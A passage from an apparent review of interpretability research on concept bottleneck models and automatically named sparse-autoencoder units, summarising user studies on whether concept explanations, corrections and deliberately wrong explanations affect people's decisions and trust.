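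A language model can also stand in for a human reader. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had one language model write an explanation for an SAE unit from captions of image patches. Another then used the explanation to predict the unit's activation on other patches, half of them from images that activate the unit strongly and half from random images. They found that the usual quality scores for image SAEs did not agree with this test or with one another. But the test includes no near misses and few weak activations, so a name that is too broad could still score well.

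Nobody seems to have given people a discovered bottleneck's machine-made names and asked them to predict the classifier.

### Emails and sparrows

The largest study of people working with a CBM measured whether they make better decisions with it. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two experiments with 705 people. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them.

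The CBMs had six concepts each, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. A box for each concept was blue if the model had detected it and grey if not. The concepts came from the datasets rather than from automatic discovery, and the participants read instructions about them beforehand, so the names were about as good as concept names can be. The table shows how often people were right.

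| What people saw | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| The model's prediction | 81% | 79% |
| The prediction and the concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The same, with concepts they could correct | 83% | 83% |

Showing people the concepts raised their accuracy by two to four points over showing only the model's prediction, but neither difference was statistically significant. Someone who always copied the model would have scored 80%. On emails, the concepts did help people catch the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, 68% of answers were right with the concepts, compared with 55% with only the prediction. On sparrows, the concepts made no significant difference when the model was wrong.

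Letting people correct the concepts helped on one task at most. Participants mostly changed the right boxes. On sparrows, they changed 33% of the boxes that disagreed with the dataset's labels and 5% of those that agreed. On emails, they changed 22% and 9%. Sparrow answers were right 88% of the time when people had changed a box and 79% when they had not, while the figures for emails were 82% and 83%. In each experiment, about a third of the people who could change boxes never did. Excluding these people raised sparrow accuracy to 86%, which was barely significantly better than the bare prediction. People who change boxes may be more careful in general, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, because the same exclusion made no difference on emails.

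The concepts for emails were vaguer, and the model was worse at detecting some of them. It sorted 92.3% of test emails correctly, but it detected "attachment interaction" in only 7% of the emails labelled with it. When two of the researchers marked the concepts by hand, they agreed on 74% of the email labels and 90% of the sparrow labels.

Bogani and colleagues used the sparrow labels to test how wrongly detected concepts affect trust in correct predictions. Among people who could see the concepts but not change them, each wrongly detected concept lowered the odds of accepting a correct prediction by 28%. If acceptance starts at 90%, it falls to about 87% after one such error and 82% after two, the most in any photograph. The odds did not fall among people who could change the concepts. The difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.042), and the drop in the first group was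 not significant on its own (p = 0.415), so this is only weak evidence.

If the effect is real, it should apply to wrong names too. A reader who sees a blue "striped chest" box beside a plain-chested bird can't tell whether the detector made a mistake or the unit never had much to do with stripes. Seeing "gentoo" at the top of the list for a bee eater could therefore lead some readers to distrust a correct prediction.

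Correcting a model's concepts may also lead people to trust it too much. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) found that experts who could not correct the concepts agreed with the model 81% of the time, though it was right only about 70% of the time. Experts who could correct them agreed 66% of the time and were more accurate. In a second experiment, lay people followed the model more after correcting its concepts, but this improved their results only when the model was inaccurate. Bogani and colleagues point out that the lay experiment used the card game blackjack and had just 13 people per group.

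### Explanations that are wrong on purpose

Testing whether people notice bad concept names requires deliberately showing them some. There seems to be no such study, although it would be easy to run, since shuffling the names in a bottleneck leaves its predictions unchanged. The nearest evidence comes from studies of other kinds of explanation.

*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) showed people heat maps of the parts of a photograph that had supposedly influenced a model's guess at a person's age. Some of the maps were deliberately spurious or random. People rated the good maps 5.37 out of 7, the spurious ones 5.05 and the random ones 4.71. The faulty maps did not significantly reduce how closely people followed the model's guesses. Most participants called the explanations reasonable even when the maps obviously missed the face.

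*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) included a placebo. People judged how large a model's error was, given a written explanation of that case, an explanation of a different case, or no explanation. Their accuracy did not really differ (47.9%, 45.8% and 45.0%, respectively). Their average confidence was 3.95, 3.90 and 3.81. Confidence was significantly higher with real explanations than with none, and the increase with placebos narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), so an explanation of the wrong case may reassure people about as much as the right one.

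Other results suggest that people do notice nonsensical explanations. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), people trusted a classifier of medium accuracy most when its explanations were faithful and distrusted it most when they were random. A name like "truth" on a photograph of a plaque is probably closer to a random explanation than to a misplaced heat map, but "canoeing" on a picture of a lake is not, because it looks plausible.

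A plausible explanation can lead people to trust a model they would otherwise reject. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 domain experts saw different explanations of a model that used race and gender. They were willing to deploy it when the explanation left these out and unwilling when it included them, despite a clear warning that the explanations weren't causal. A concept name could mislead in the same way if a unit that responds to a person's gender were called "kitchen".

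### The case for automatic names

Automatic names still have advantages. A person who spent one minute on each of Discover-then-Name's 8,192 units would need more than 136 hours, and would have to start again with every new dictionary. Sinha and Zhang describe concepts learned without labels as low in trust but easy to scale. One could instead show only images, as Schrodi and colleagues mostly do. They grant that images may carry more information but say that text is faster to read.

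Unlike an index such as 1985, a name can also be checked, because it implies which images should activate the unit. If the name is wrong, it is easy to correct, because renaming a unit changes no weights or predictions.

Names can also reveal reasons that nobody would have listed in advance. When "canoeing" appeared among the concepts for waterbirds, Rao and colleagues concluded that the classifier was using the scenery. Rough names are often good enough for this. In another example, the model misclassified a water jug as a lemon, with "yellow", "fruits" and "balloons" as the top concepts. There were no balloons in the picture, but that unit had probably responded to a round, lemon-like shape, and the three names together explain the mistake well.

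### What to show beside a name

The usual display is a word and a number. A more careful one would add evidence for and against the word, chosen so that it could reveal each of the errors above. For example, suppose the made-up "striped" unit, which responds to 100 zebras and only 20 of 900 other striped things, responds only weakly to those 20.

| Beside the name | Entry for "striped" | Error it can expose |
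|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the unit over all images, for the best few names | striped 0.32, zebra 0.89 | Any of them, if a better name is available |
| Images from the weak end of the unit's range | shirts and flags | Right only for the strongest images |
| Images that show the named thing while the unit is silent | 880 of 1,000 | Too broad |
| Images that activate the unit without the named thing | 5 of 125 | Too narrow, or an absent associate |

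The last two rows are counterexamples, which a person or a program has to find. A model like SigLIP could search for them automatically, but it might make the same mistakes as the model that chose the name.

The display should also show how strongly each unit responded. Bogani and colleagues showed only blue and grey boxes, and had to warn people that the same boxes could lead to different predictions, because the prediction also depends on how strong each detection is.

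Readers can learn even more by trying their own inputs. *ConceptViz* (2025) describes a tool for doing this with SAE units in a language model. A user exploring units for superheroes tested a related one and found that it responded to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not to traditional heroes such as Hercules. The name "superhero" would therefore have been both too broad and too narrow, and a list of the passages that activate the unit most strongly might well not have shown that.

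Showing more evidence on the screen has drawbacks, though. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), people tended to become more confident in a wrong prediction as they were shown more explanation. More evidence also takes longer to read, which is partly why Bogani and colleagues kept to six concepts. A display could show the counterexamples only when someone clicks on a concept, but in Bogani and colleagues' experiments, about a third of the people who could click on the concepts never did.
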